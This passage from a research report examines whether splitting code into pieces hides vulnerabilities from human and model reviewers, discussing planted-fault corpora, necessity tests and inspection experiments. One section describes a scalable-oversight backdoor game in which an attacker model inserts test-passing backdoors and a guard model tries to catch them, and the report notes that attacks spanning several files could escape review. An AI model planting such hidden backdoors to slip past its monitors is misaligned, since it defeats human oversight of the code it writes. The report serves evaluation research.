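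### Why most planted faults stay in one file

Of CyberForge's 1,034 faults, 1,025 changed a single file, and none changed more than three. In 944 cases the edit was one continuous block, and the median edit changed two lines.

Lbath and colleagues compared these edits with 300 repairs of real vulnerabilities. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. For comparison, they also measured the gap between two sets of real repairs.

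| What they counted | Planted and real | Two sets of real repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Functions changed | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files changed | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks changed | 0.243 | 0.205 |

They emphasise the number of functions, where the planted faults differ from real ones by less than the real ones differ from each other. The number of files matters more for a study of splitting, and there the gap between planted and real faults is 0.123, almost twice the difference among real ones. Since 99.1% of the planted faults changed one file, this gap implies that 12% to 13% of the real repairs changed more than one. The corpus has less than a tenth of the multi-file edits it would have at that rate.

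The original plan, in Lbath's short research proposal *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), was to make small changes across several files and to prefer faults that involve more than one function. The fuzzer-guided pipeline, which supplied 643 of the faults, later ruled out multi-file edits. Other instructions to models also favour local faults. *WitnessGym* (2026), for example, prompts the model to keep its edit localized.

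Models may also prefer small edits when nobody asks for them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to plant and to repair bugs. When simply asked for bugs, the model ended up making superficial one-line changes. The researchers got more complex bugs by telling it to remove whole stretches of code or undo past changes, and they could require a minimum number of changed files.

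However, some of CyberForge's 1,025 single-file faults may still be spanning faults, as many interface mutants are. For instance, the corpus includes 134 uses of NULL pointers, some of which may depend on code in two files, as the libgit2 fault does. An experimenter would have to examine each fault to find out.

### How many faults to plant in one file

Planting several faults in each file would save work, but it can distort the comparison between whole files and pieces. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, took files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in four languages and had a model add 1, 3, 5 or 9 vulnerabilities of different types. Five other runs of the experiment, one for each model under test, asked for a list of every type present. These are the detection rates for Llama-3.3-70B, which they rate as the best overall:

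| Language | 1 per file | 3 per file | 5 per file | 9 per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In the C files with the most vulnerabilities, the model found about four of the nine. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that models tend to stop after finding a few problems. That doesn't explain the Python results, where the detection rate was highest in files with nine vulnerabilities.

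Flawed planting may explain part of the decline. The answer key lists the vulnerabilities the researchers asked the model to add, but they describe no PoC or other check that it did. If it added only six of nine, a perfect reviewer would score 67%. Most models also almost never named a type missing from the key, which is surprising for thousands of files of ordinary code with bugs of their own. Mistral's Python results match its C results in every figure, so one set is probably a copying error. The models are old by now, and newer ones may search more thoroughly.

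Even so, the possible bias is large enough to be worth avoiding. Suppose an experimenter plants nine faults in a C file and then cuts the file into nine pieces with one fault each. If the rates in the table held for pieces, detection would rise from 46% to 94% because each reading had fewer faults to report. Real files seldom contain nine vulnerabilities, so most of this gain would disappear in practice. But in the experiment, the gain could easily outweigh a serious drop in detection of faults that span pieces.

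The safest design is to plant one fault in each copy of the project and to include some copies with none, so that reviewers can't assume there is something to find. Planting only one fault per copy also prevents faults from interfering with each other's proofs, because a program that crashes on one fault may never reach another. If separate copies take too many resources, the experimenter can plant several faults in one copy, as long as no file contains parts of more than one fault.

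### A backdoor game with small programs

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, and one of its tests was a backdoor game. An attacking model receives one of 225 short Python programs written for competition problems. It proposes five ideas for a backdoor, implements the most promising one and supplies an input that triggers it. The altered program must pass the original tests but give a wrong answer on that input, and the attacker gets up to five attempts. This meaning of "backdoor" is looser than the one used elsewhere in this report, since a wrong answer needn't give anyone access or control.

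A second model, the guard, then reads the problem and the whole altered program, with all comments removed. It judges five times whether the code contains a backdoor, and the majority decides.

The strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest guards. Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers won more often because they were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the guard.

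The guard's win rate can overstate its detection rate, because the guard also wins whenever the attacker fails to make a working backdoor. If the attacker makes working backdoors in 40% of the programs and the guard flags half of those, the guard wins 60% + 20% = 80% of the games but detects only 50% of the backdoors. The game also has no clean programs, so a guard that always answered "backdoor" would flag every working backdoor. The guard only has to give a verdict, without saying where the backdoor is or how it works.

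Within these limits, the game measures how well a model reads code when it can see all of it. In the co-location model, *c* is 1 and the detection rate is *p*₁. The game provides a baseline for small programs but can't be used to measure what splitting would hide. Engels and colleagues note that real attacks can span several files. Using the same design to study splitting would require larger programs, clean controls, and faults known to cross a boundary.

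### Testing whether every part is needed

A fault planted by editing two files spans them only if it needs both edits. Yang and colleagues asked attackers to spread a fault over at least two changes, and 423 of the 427 valid attacks altered two or more, but that count doesn't show that the fault needed them all.

Wang and colleagues required such proof for every attack in PRWeaver. They remove one part at a time from the complete attack. Each reduced version must still build and pass the project's tests, but the PoC must fail. Write *A* for the set of all parts, *T* = 1 if a version builds and passes its tests, and *P* = 1 if the PoC works on it. The necessity test is then

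*T*(*A*) = 1 and *P*(*A*) = 1, and for every part *j*, *T*(*A* without *j*) = 1 and *P*(*A* without *j*) = 0

The original program must also pass its tests and resist the PoC. Checking a fault with *m* parts therefore requires *m* + 2 versions, or four for a two-part fault.

An invented program that prints name badges shows how this works. If a guest leaves the name blank, the badge should read "GUEST". The work is divided between two files:

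```python
# names.py
def read_name(line):
    name = line.strip()
    if name == "":
        return "Guest"
    return name

# badge.py
def badge(line):
    name = read_name(line)
    if name is None:
        return "GUEST"
    return name.upper()
```

The planted fault has two parts. In `names.py`, the function now returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when the name is blank. In `badge.py`, the two lines that handle `None` are gone. The project's only test checks that the name "Ada" gives "ADA", and the PoC is a blank name.

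| Version | Test with "Ada" | Blank name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | prints "GUEST" |
| Both parts | passes | crashes |
| Only the change to `names.py` | passes | prints "GUEST" |
| Only the change to `badge.py` | passes | prints "GUEST" |

With only `names.py` changed, `badge.py` still handles `None`. With only `badge.py` changed, `None` never arrives. The crash needs both changes, so the fault passes.

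Requiring each reduced version to build and pass its tests prevents a false result. If one part defined a function that the other part called, leaving out the definition would break the program, and the PoC would fail whether or not the definition contributed to the vulnerability.

Using the same PoC for every case also matters. Wei and colleagues use a similar test for ordinary bugs. They restore one changed file at a time and require at least one failing test to pass again. Suppose one edit makes a program print dates wrongly and another, in a different file, makes it print prices wrongly. Restoring either file makes a failing test pass, so both files count as necessary, although these are two separate bugs that a reviewer could find one file at a time. With a single PoC that demonstrates the wrong date, the change to the prices would count as unnecessary.

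The necessity test also separates a spanning fault from the same fault repeated in several places. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server in which several functions let a user read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one of these functions, so a defender has to repair them all. If the exploit tries each function in turn, repairing one won't stop it, so no single function is necessary. A reviewer who sees any one of them can recognise a vulnerability.

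### Why a necessary part may still look wrong alone

Suppose the change to `badge.py` had instead produced this:

```python
def badge(line):
    name = read_name(line)
    if name is None:
        return name.upper()
    return name.upper()
```

All four results in the table stay the same. A blank name crashes the program only if `names.py` returns `None`, so both parts are still necessary. But anyone who reads `badge.py` can see that the code checks for `None` and then treats it as text. One file is enough to recognise the fault, so it isn't a spanning fault.

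Even if a failure requires several pieces of code, the fault spans them only if a reader needs to see more than one to understand the failure. This distinction may help explain why presenting Wang and colleagues' attacks as separate changes altered detection by at most five percentage points, although their reviewers could also consult the rest of the repository.

The necessity test also doesn't help with a spanning fault that takes a single edit, such as the swapped arguments in `refund(order, customer)`, because there are no other edits to separate it from. Keeping only faults with two or more necessary edits would exclude many of the interface mutants that suit this kind of study.

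Human judgement is therefore needed too. Two reviewers checked each of Wang and colleagues' attacks for plausibility, including whether the boundaries between its parts looked like normal engineering. They agreed 94% of the time, and their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.87 out of 1. But the reviewers had the description of the attack and its PoC, and people who already know what a fault is can't easily tell whether they would have noticed half of it on its own.

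A better check would use reviewers who know nothing about the fault. Some would see only the first file, some only the second, and some both. Others would see the original versions of the same files, to measure how often reviewers flag that code even without the fault. As in the main experiment, a reviewer would get credit only for explaining how the fault works.

Suppose 60% of reviewers explain the badge fault when they see both files, 5% when they see only `names.py`, and 10% when they see only `badge.py`. If separate reviewers read the two files, the chance that at least one of them explains the fault is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or about 15%. Separating the files lowers the chance of an explanation by about 45 percentage points. In the version with the obvious mistake, perhaps 55% would explain the fault from `badge.py` alone, and separating the files would make little difference.

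The number of reviewers limits what this check can establish. If none of 20 reviewers recognises a part, the true recognition rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A stronger reviewer may also recognise a part that weaker ones missed, so the result applies only to the kind of reviewer tested.

Selecting faults can also introduce circular reasoning. If an experimenter keeps only the faults that reviewers failed to recognise from separate parts, and then tests the same reviewers on separate parts, splitting is bound to look harmful. Some of those faults will also have been selected only because a few reviewers missed them by chance. The experimenter should use different reviewers for the check, keep every fault that has a valid PoC, and use the results only to label faults as spanning or not before the main test begins.

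### What to record about each fault

The number of files edited to insert a fault is easy to count, but the experimenter should also record how many files a reader needs to recognize the fault. Both counts help explain why a splitting scheme hides one fault and not another.

*Call distance* can be defined as the smallest number of calls that connect the functions involved in a fault. If one function calls the other, the distance is 1. If neither calls the other but a third function calls both, it is 2. A tool that follows calls to a depth of two could include a fault at distance 2 if it starts at a function that calls the others, directly or indirectly. Two functions that communicate only through a database may have no connecting calls, in which case the experimenter should record that instead of a number.

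It is also worth recording whether a check is missing or some existing code is wrong. Missing checks gave CodeRabbit particular trouble, and slices can separate the code that should contain a check from the code that shows why it is needed. Here is how some of the faults described so far would look in such a record:

| Fault | Files edited | Files a reader needs | Call distance | Missing or wrong |
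|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guetzli's unchecked length | 1 | 1 | 0 | Missing check |
| Swapped `refund` arguments | 1 | 2 | 1 | Wrong arguments |
| libgit2's empty packet, if put back | 1 | 2 | 1 | Wrong return value |
| Badge printer, first version | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wrong return value and missing check |

Finally, the record should list the exact lines a reader needs to identify the fault, including lines that the experimenter didn't change. A program can then run each splitting scheme and check whether any piece contains all the lines for a given fault. That gives *c*, the share of co-located faults, before anyone reviews any code. A missing check has no line to list, so the record should give where the check belongs and the code that shows it is needed.

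## Experiments with human reviewers

A program can check whether a piece contains all the lines needed to recognise a fault. Researchers have to test with people whether a reviewer will notice the fault there, and whether a reviewer who has only half of a fault will go looking for the other half.

### Defects that need code from elsewhere

*Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes three studies of Java code inspection that Dunsmore carried out with Marc Roper and Murray Wood at the University of Strathclyde. The studies used 47, 64 and 69 computer science students as reviewers. A Java program consists of *classes*, each of which combines data with the functions that work on it, called *methods*. A single operation often runs through short methods in several classes, so a reader may have to open all of those classes to follow it.

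Before the first study, the students had spent six weeks writing a library lending system. They then received about 200 lines of new code that extended the system, with a specification and a class diagram, and had up to two hours to find the defects. The code had two versions, each with ten defects. Some defects were planted, and the rest were mistakes the course lecturer made while writing the code. The results cover 41 of the 47 students, who found 6.5 of the ten defects on average.

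Dunsmore calls a defect *delocalised* if a reader needs information from outside the code under inspection to understand it fully. Nine of the 20 defects were delocalised:

| Defects | Share of students who found each one | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 9 delocalised | 100%, 91%, 74%, 50%, 50%, 48%, 42%, 0%, 0% | 51% |
| 11 local | 100%, 94%, 89%, 87%, 87%, 83%, 74%, 74%, 67%, 48%, 33% | 76% |

One delocalised defect was in a method called `purge`, which deletes reservations that are out of date. Slightly simplified, its loop was:

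```java
for (int i = 0; i < reservations.size(); i++) {
    if (today.after(reservations.elementAt(i))) {
        reservations.removeElementAt(i);
    }
}
```

The method `after` compares two dates, but here the code passes it a reservation instead of the reservation's date. Java accepts this because `after` takes any object. When the object isn't a date, `after` returns false, so the program never deletes anything. To be sure of the mistake, a reader has to know what `elementAt` returns, what `after` does with it, and that reservations have a separate method for getting the date, none of which is in `purge`. Half of the students who had this version found the defect.

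The two zeros in the table come from a single defect that appeared in both versions of the code, a loop that deletes items from a list while stepping through it, as the one above does. When the program deletes item 3, item 4 moves into its place, and the loop goes on to the new item 4 without checking the one that moved. If this defect is counted once, the mean for delocalised defects rises to 57%. If it is excluded, the mean is 65%, and the gap between delocalised and local defects shrinks from 25 points to 11. A reader who knows how Java's lists work could find this defect without seeing more of the program, so it provides little evidence about the effect of splitting code.

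Delocalised defects are therefore not quite the same as spanning faults, and one of the "local" defects was itself a spanning fault. It was a call to `purge` a few lines too early, which a reader could recognise as a defect only by combining the call with the body of `purge`, further down in the same 200 lines. Even with both parts in one piece, only a third of the students found it, the lowest rate of any local defect, and five of the six who did found it late in their inspection.

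The students missed delocalised defects even though they could also consult the code outside the 200 lines, which contained the missing information. The times at which they reported defects suggest that most of them read the code in the order it was printed and didn't jump to a method when they reached a call to it. But almost everyone found two delocalised defects that contradicted the class diagram and what the students already knew about libraries. In the co-location model, the detection rate *p*₀ for faults that no piece contains in full can therefore be high if the visible half contradicts something the reader knows.

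The 25-point gap has two weaknesses as a measure of how much splitting reduces detection. It compares different defects, and the delocalised ones may have been harder to find for other reasons. It also rests on only 20 defects, which vary widely. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval for the gap of about −3 to +54 points.

Professionals had a similar impression of which defects cause trouble. Dunsmore surveyed 13 people who worked with object-oriented code, and 12 said that the necessary information for problematic defects was spread across several classes. None chose defects with all the information in one method. The survey is too small to be strong evidence, and it records opinions about defects people remember, which excludes any they never found.

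### Whether a reading technique can help

The second study tested a way to carry knowledge from one piece to the next. Reviewers began with the classes that depended least on others and wrote a short description of what each method changes and returns. When a later class called that method, they could read the description instead of the code. For the `purge` loop, a note that `after` returns false for anything but a date would have been enough to expose the mistake.

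The 64 students found slightly more defects with this systematic technique than when they read the code however they liked, but the difference was not statistically significant. Delocalised defects were again harder to find. One advantage of the technique was that every defect was found by at least one student using it, whereas some defects were missed by everyone who read without a technique. The study may have underestimated the technique's value, because the students spent their limited time writing the descriptions. A team would benefit mainly when other reviewers used those descriptions later, which the experiment did not test.

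In the third study, 69 students inspected part of an airline booking system with 14 planted defects, eight of them delocalised. One group used the systematic technique again. Another worked through a checklist of 18 questions, such as whether each method returns the right value. The last group traced the calls from class to class in *use cases*, which are typical tasks such as cancelling a booking.

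| Technique (23 students each) | Defects found, out of 14 | False alarms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

The evidence that the techniques differ is weak. A test of all three gave a *p*-value of about 0.09, so differences this large would arise by chance in roughly one experiment in eleven. The checklist also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote it after seeing which defects students missed in the first two studies. Students reported about one false alarm for every two real defects with each technique. All the students missed one particular defect, and defects that involved something missing from the code tended to be hard to find, as missing checks were for CodeRabbit.

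In this study, the delocalised defects were no longer concentrated among the hardest to find. Dunsmore and colleagues saw this as a sign that the techniques were helping. But these particular defects may simply have been easier, and the study had no group reading without a technique to test which explanation was right.

A later experiment with the same code supports the second explanation a little. McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques*, gave the 14 defects to 36 students and 26 professional programmers. Each used a checklist or one of two use-case techniques. The reviewers could also open four other classes and the documentation for Java's library. The averages for each technique combine into these detection rates:

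| Reviewers | 8 delocalised defects | 6 local defects |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20% | 21% |
| Professionals | 33% | 40% |

The students showed almost no gap. They may have struggled too much for one to appear, because they had little training and didn't know the system. They found far fewer defects than Dunsmore's students. The professionals did significantly better than the students on the full set and on the delocalised defects, but their 7-point gap was still well below the 25-point gap in Dunsmore's first study. The choice of technique made no significant difference in either group. Eight professionals said a programming environment would have made the inspection easier. Such software lets a reader jump from a call to the method it calls, so looking beyond the piece at hand takes less effort.

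None of these experiments varied how the code was divided. Everyone in a group read the same classes, and the researchers compared defects or reading techniques. The experiments show that people often miss faults that depend on code elsewhere, even when they are free to read that code, but they can't show how many more people would find the same faults if all the relevant code were in one piece.

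### Slices and original files

Papotti, Tuma and Massacci (2025), in *On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection*, did vary the code that reviewers saw. Between 2017 and 2023, 236 master's students on security courses looked for vulnerable lines in Java files from Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. Some got the original file and others got a slice of it. The vulnerabilities were of four types:

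- injection, where input from a user ends up running as a command
- broken access control
- insecure settings
- cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser

With two forms of the code for each type, there were eight conditions and about 30 students in each.

Papotti and colleagues scored the students' answers under two rules. Under the strict rule, an answer counted as correct only if the student marked exactly the vulnerable lines. The looser rule also allowed marks up to three lines away. They took this idea from `git diff`, a command that shows changed lines with a few unchanged ones around them.

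| Question | Exact lines | Within three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Did more students find at least something with a slice? | Yes | Yes |
| Among students who found something, did slices help them find more? | No, the results were equivalent | Yes |

An earlier two-page account of the experiment, *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection* (2024), also reported that slices helped students find at least some correct lines, but it described the two forms as equivalent for students who had done so. The fuller analysis shows that this second conclusion depends on the scoring rule.

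Guessing may account for part of the benefit of slices. A student who marks five lines at random has a 1.7% chance of hitting the only vulnerable line in a hypothetical 300-line file, and a 16.7% chance in a 30-line slice that contains it. Slices would therefore help students find the line even if nobody understood the code. Requiring students to explain the fault would remove most of this advantage.

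However, slices may have helped more than the finding of equivalence suggests. That finding covers only students who found something, and slices helped more students do so. If these additional students were weaker than the rest, they would have lowered the average for slices. An equal average could therefore mean that slices helped students of the same ability find more. The fairest comparison includes every student and gives a zero to those who found nothing.

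The larger limitation for the study of splitting is that the researchers gave the slicing tool perfect starting lines, chosen with knowledge of the vulnerability, so the slices were oracle pieces. This was a sensible way to test whether less code helps a reader, because a badly chosen slice would have confounded the result, but it doesn't show how often a tool would produce a good slice without that knowledge.

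The slices also stayed within a single method. For libgit2's empty packet, a slice would contain the line that reads the packet's type but not the parser code that caused the problem, and no choice of starting line would put both in the same slice. The slices were a variant of thin slices, which leave out many of the conditions that a security check may depend on. The study is good evidence that cutting irrelevant code helps inexperienced reviewers find a vulnerability within one method, but it provides very little evidence about spanning faults.

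### One change or two

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested a division that many teams already use. Their 28 reviewers were a mix of professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. All reviewed the same changes to JPacman, a game of about 3,000 lines that a university uses for teaching. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. One part gave an enemy in the game new behaviour, and the other reorganised a method that all the enemies share. Half of the reviewers received everything in one pull request, and the other half received a separate request for each part.

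| Result | One request (14 reviewers) | Two requests (14 reviewers) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average minutes | 14.2 | 13.4 | 0.66 |

di Biase and colleagues conclude that splitting the changes reduced false alarms and did not affect the number of defects found. They recommend splitting as good practice.

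The sample is much too small to establish that detection stayed the same. Reviewers found 48% of the defects in the single request and 40% in the split one, a loss of 7 points. The reported means and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a loss of about 26 points to a gain of 12. Splitting could have made reviewers miss more than half of the defects they would otherwise have found, and this experiment might well not have detected it. If splitting truly makes no difference and reviewers vary as much as these did, an experiment would need about 390 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss. Its result would still apply only to these three defects, one of which only one reviewer found.

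The result for false alarms is also less secure than it looks. The reported standard deviations imply that six people in the first group raised one false alarm each, compared with one person in the second. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.08 for six out of 14 against one out of 14. di Biase and colleagues also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Holm's correction for the first three rows of the table would require a *p* below 0.017, so 0.03 would not be significant.

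Recordings of the reviewers' screens suggest why the drop in false alarms might be real. Reviewers given the split requests opened other files more often than those given the single request, to see what called the changed code or what it called. One reviewer with the single request objected that a method was used in only one class, when classes outside the change used it too. Opening those classes would have prevented the mistake.

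Reviewers could do this checking because they could all browse the whole project on GitHub. Splitting therefore changed how the code was presented without hiding any of it, as in Wang and colleagues' test with model reviewers. The researchers also divided the changes by purpose, which, if done sensibly, is unlikely to split many faults between pieces. A reviewer who sees only the altered lines, or who gets two halves of one feature in different weeks, could do much worse.

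### What reviewers are told to look for

Instructions can change detection by more than any of the differences above. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly working software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change that registers users on a website and contains two vulnerabilities. When a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's details to a log file, where someone might read them. It also hashed passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

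Braz and colleagues gave some reviewers no special instructions and told the rest to look for security problems. Two of the security groups also got a checklist. One list had 22 questions, and the other had only the seven that were relevant to the code under review.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged details | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
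| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 relevant questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The last percentage follows from the reported count of 28 reviewers out of 41, although the paper's own table gives 61%.)

The detection rate for the two vulnerabilities together rose from 12% without instructions to 54% with the simple one-sentence request, a factor of about 4.5. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). The checklists did not significantly improve detection any further, even though the shorter one included questions that pointed to both vulnerabilities.

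Several reviewers who had received no instructions said they had concentrated on aspects of the code other than security, such as its structure. One assumed there would be a separate security assessment. An instruction to consider security can correct that assumption, but it can't supply missing knowledge, and many reviewers who overlooked MD5 didn't know it was unsafe.

Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the task. The experiment included no clean version of the code, so it isn't clear whether the instructed reviewers would also have raised more false alarms. A knowledgeable reader could recognise each vulnerability in one place, so the instructions may help less with faults that span several files. One reviewer told to look for security problems still accepted MD5, explaining, "I was expecting that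 this could be configured in another part of the software." People who review code in pieces have many more opportunities to make this kind of assumption.

An experiment on splitting therefore has to give every reviewer identically worded instructions. If people with slices are told to find the vulnerability while people with whole files are told to review the code, the wording alone could produce a difference of 40 points. Different instructions are also worth testing. An experimenter could ask reviewers to list what each piece assumes about code they can't see, then check those assumptions against the other pieces. For libgit2, the list for `smart_protocol.c` would include the assumption that a successful return always comes with a packet, and a quick look at the parser would show that this is false.

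## Experiments giving models functions, slices or whole files

Most of the human reviewers described above could open other files, but a language model without tools receives only what is in its prompt. An experimenter can therefore give it a function alone, then the same function with more of the surrounding code, and know exactly what it was given each time.

### Adding callers and callees

Lira and colleagues ran this test on functions from ReposVul, a dataset of published vulnerabilities and their repairs. They started with 509 vulnerabilities, and their results cover up to 451 functions. Four fairly cheap models judged each function alone, then with its callees (the functions it calls) or its callers. About half of the functions had callees that the researchers' tool could extract, and about half had callers. For those functions, the share that each model called vulnerable changed as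 follows:

| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Two of these eight changes are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests: the falls for GPT-4.1 Mini with callees and GPT-5 Mini with callers. The reported test statistic implies that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 52 functions as vulnerable only when it saw them alone, and 5 only when it also saw their callees. Lira and colleagues conclude that extra context doesn't consistently help and sometimes does harm.

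However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that got better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones could still have scored lower. Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini would also flag 74% of repaired functions when it saw them alone, but only 20% when it saw their callees too. It would then be useless as a reviewer without the callees and fairly good with them, but the experiment would still have recorded a 20-point loss.

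A related model, the larger GPT-4.1, does behave rather like this. Li and colleagues gave it equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul, each without context. It flagged 83% of the vulnerable functions and, judging by its accuracy of 51.9%, about 80% of the repaired ones.

The faults may also not have needed context. Lira and colleagues kept functions that had callers or callees, but a function can have both and still contain a fault obvious from its own code. One person graded 986 explanations that the models gave after seeing the function alone, and judged the type, location and cause of the fault all correct in 94% of them. Either most of these faults were recognisable from one function, or the models remembered the published vulnerabilities from training. In both cases the callers and callees had little to add, so the experiment is better evidence about whether extra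 code distracts models than about whether they can detect faults that span functions.

### Selecting the context first

Li and colleagues, who found that raw context didn't help two small models, also built CPRVul, a system that selects the context. An analysis tool first collects a function's callers, callees and global variables. GPT-4.1 then writes a short security profile of each, noting for instance whether a caller passes on unchecked user input, and scores its relevance to the function under review. CPRVul keeps the highest-scoring items that fit in the reviewing model's context window.

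Li and colleagues trained the reviewing model, a version of the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, to reason about a function together with its context. GPT-4.1 was given the repair and a description of the vulnerability when it wrote the training examples, but the trained model receives neither during testing.

Half of the test functions were vulnerable and half were repaired, so always answering "vulnerable" would give an accuracy of 50%. On PrimeVul, CPRVul reached 67.8%, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder, which was given only the functions. Its lead was 10 points on the dataset TitanVul and 7 on CleanVul. But these comparisons change the model as well as the context. CPRVul's larger version has 32 billion parameters and was specially trained in reasoning, while UniXcoder is a small classifier.

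Li and colleagues provide a better guide by removing one part of CPRVul at a time while keeping the same Qwen model. Without the training in reasoning, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, to little better than chance. Without the selection of context, it fell by only about 2 points on each dataset. Selected context alone made two small models, UniXcoder and CodeBERT, slightly less accurate on all three datasets.

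Those 2 points conceal two larger changes. The false-alarm rates below follow from the reported accuracy and detection rates:

| Dataset | Detection without selection | Detection with selection | False alarms without selection | False alarms with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 75% | 68% | 44% | 33% |
| TitanVul | 76% | 76% | 31% | 29% |
| CleanVul | 65% | 62% | 40% | 32% |

With selection, the model did not find more vulnerabilities, and on PrimeVul it found fewer, but it also raised fewer false alarms on repaired code. A test with only vulnerable functions would not have measured that improvement, so selection would have appeared to make the system worse.

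Li and colleagues don't specify whether the version without selection saw the function alone or the function with unselected context, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of context. A clearer control is to run the same model on single functions, as *Antaeus* (2026) does with the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. *DREA* (2026) tests on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python code. It attributes its improvement mainly to letting a planning model request context as it develops a hypothesis about the fault.

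The results by vulnerability type give some reason to think that context matters more for spanning faults. CPRVul's largest gain over UniXcoder on PrimeVul was for faults in permissions and access control, where accuracy rose from 52% to 79%. Li and colleagues suggest that programs often spread such checks over several functions, so a caller can reveal whether a check exists. For double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, accuracy on TitanVul fell from 69% to 62%. These figures come from only 48 and 29 functions, and the change of model also affects them.

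All the functions in both studies came from known repairs, so they were oracle pieces. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) criticises earlier tests for taking context only from around the lines a repair changed. Such tests can't measure how many false alarms a model would raise over an entire project.

### Slices chosen by a query

Lekssays and colleagues tried to choose slices without knowing where the fault was. Their system, LLMxCPG, uses a *code property graph*, which combines a program's grammatical structure, order of execution and dependences. They trained a model to read code and write queries that search this graph for paths from a source of data to a risky use of that data.

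One example is a vulnerability in a Linux wireless driver. The driver reads the length of an incoming frame, applies a check that allows lengths slightly too large for the buffer, and then passes the length to a function that extends the buffer. The query searches for every path from the length to that function call. The system adds any other variables on the lines in those paths and traces backwards from everything it has collected. This reduces an 85-line function to an 18-line slice, which a second trained model then labels as vulnerable or safe.

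The slices were 68% shorter than the original code for functions from PrimeVul and 91% shorter for samples from ReposVul, which averaged 659 lines. Lekssays and colleagues report that LLMxCPG improved on earlier detectors by 15 to 40 points of *F1*. This score combines the detection rate, *R*, with the precision, *P*, which is the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model can score well on F1 by flagging nearly everything. If half of the samples are vulnerable, a model that flags all of them has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. LLMxCPG had an F1 of 0.70 on SVEN, a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier detector. It flagged 95% of the vulnerable functions there, and its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 75% of the repaired ones. On ReposVul its F1 was 0.61, lower than the score for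 always answering "vulnerable".

To test the slicing itself, Lekssays and colleagues gave the second model the full code instead:

| Dataset | Accuracy with slices | Accuracy with full code |
|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by AI) | 81% | 68% |
| PrimeVul | 73% | 49% |
| SVEN | 60% | 51% |

Slices look much better in this comparison, but the model was trained for this task only on slices. A fair test would compare it with a second copy trained on full code.

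Lekssays and colleagues had three security experts check 50 of the queries, but didn't measure how often the slices lost the fault across a whole dataset. Of the 25 queries whose slices the second model had labelled correctly, 76% matched the vulnerability and captured a useful path. Of the 25 whose slices it had labelled wrongly, only 28% did, while 40% targeted the wrong type of vulnerability and 32% targeted the right type but missed essential code.

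Combining these figures with the 60% accuracy on SVEN gives a rough estimate for the share of successful queries of 0.60 × 76% + 0.40 × 28%, or about 57%. The estimate is very uncertain because each group had only 25 queries, and some were for repaired code, which has no fault for a slice to miss. But it suggests that *c*, the share of faults that are co-located in a slice, may be far below 1 even when the tool starts from a single function. In many of LLMxCPG's errors, the second model did not receive the code it needed.

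The queries also have to suit the faults. Lekssays and colleagues designed LLMxCPG for a few kinds of memory error. Li and colleagues used a broader selection of PrimeVul functions, which includes faulty access control and leaks of private data. On that selection, LLMxCPG detected only 36% of the vulnerable functions, and its accuracy was 50.4%.

### One path at a time

A slice usually contains every path to a risky operation, including harmless paths. Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) separated these paths in *Trace Gadgets*. Their tool traces each path through a Java web application from an incoming request to an operation such as a database command. It removes statements that don't affect that operation and merges the rest into a single function, even if they came from several classes.

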